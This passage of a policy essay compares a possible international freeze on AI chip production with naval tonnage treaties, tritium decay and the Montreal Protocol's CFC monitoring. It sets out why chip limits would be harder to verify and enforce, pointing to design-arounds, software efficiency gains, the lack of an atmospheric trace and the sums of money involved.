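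Chip makers may design around a freeze's definition of an AI chip, as navies designed cruisers to fit the 10,000-ton limit. Nvidia has already designed chips to fit just below American export limits. Better software can also improve existing chips, much as modernization improved old ships. Engineers could raise an old ship's speed by a few knots, but software has recently cut the computing needed for a given AI capability about threefold a year.

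#### No fixed law of decay

Tritium is attractive for arms control mainly because nobody can slow its decay. If each side knew the other's starting amount and could rule out new production, it could calculate how much the other had left. The same calculation would be unreliable for chips, because how quickly they fail depends partly on how their owners treat them, and a secret stockpile of unpowered chips might remain almost intact.

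Negotiators could copy tritium's decay by setting a ceiling on each country's computing power that fell 5.5 percent a year. For declared chips, the schedule would be as predictable as radioactive decay, but inspectors would have to enforce it, whereas tritium decays on its own.

#### No record in the air

Making chips leaves no lasting, worldwide trace like that of CFC-11. Chip factories release some unusual gases, but many ordinary factories use the same ones, so air samples could not show that a plant was making AI chips. Inspectors would have to depend on records, visits and intelligence.

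Even a record as good as the one for CFC-11 might be too slow and too coarse for a chip freeze. The increase Montzka and colleagues found was about 4 percent of the gas's peak emissions in the late 1980s. The same share of estimated AI chip production in 2026 would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents a year, more than the million in the earlier example of a 29-day training run. The ozone layer could withstand several years of a violation on that scale, because the damage built up slowly and partly reversed when emissions fell. If a government used secret chips to build a superintelligent system, other governments might not have several years to respond.

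#### No ready substitute to sell

Ending CFC production was easier than freezing AI chip production would be, because chemical companies could sell substitutes to the same customers. Chipmakers could switch some plants to other products, but they would have no permitted replacement for AI accelerators.

A freeze on AI chips would also involve much more money than the Montreal Protocol has. Rich countries pay developing ones to comply with the protocol through a fund that spent roughly $4 billion in its first three decades. Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $107.6 billion, about 27 times as much.
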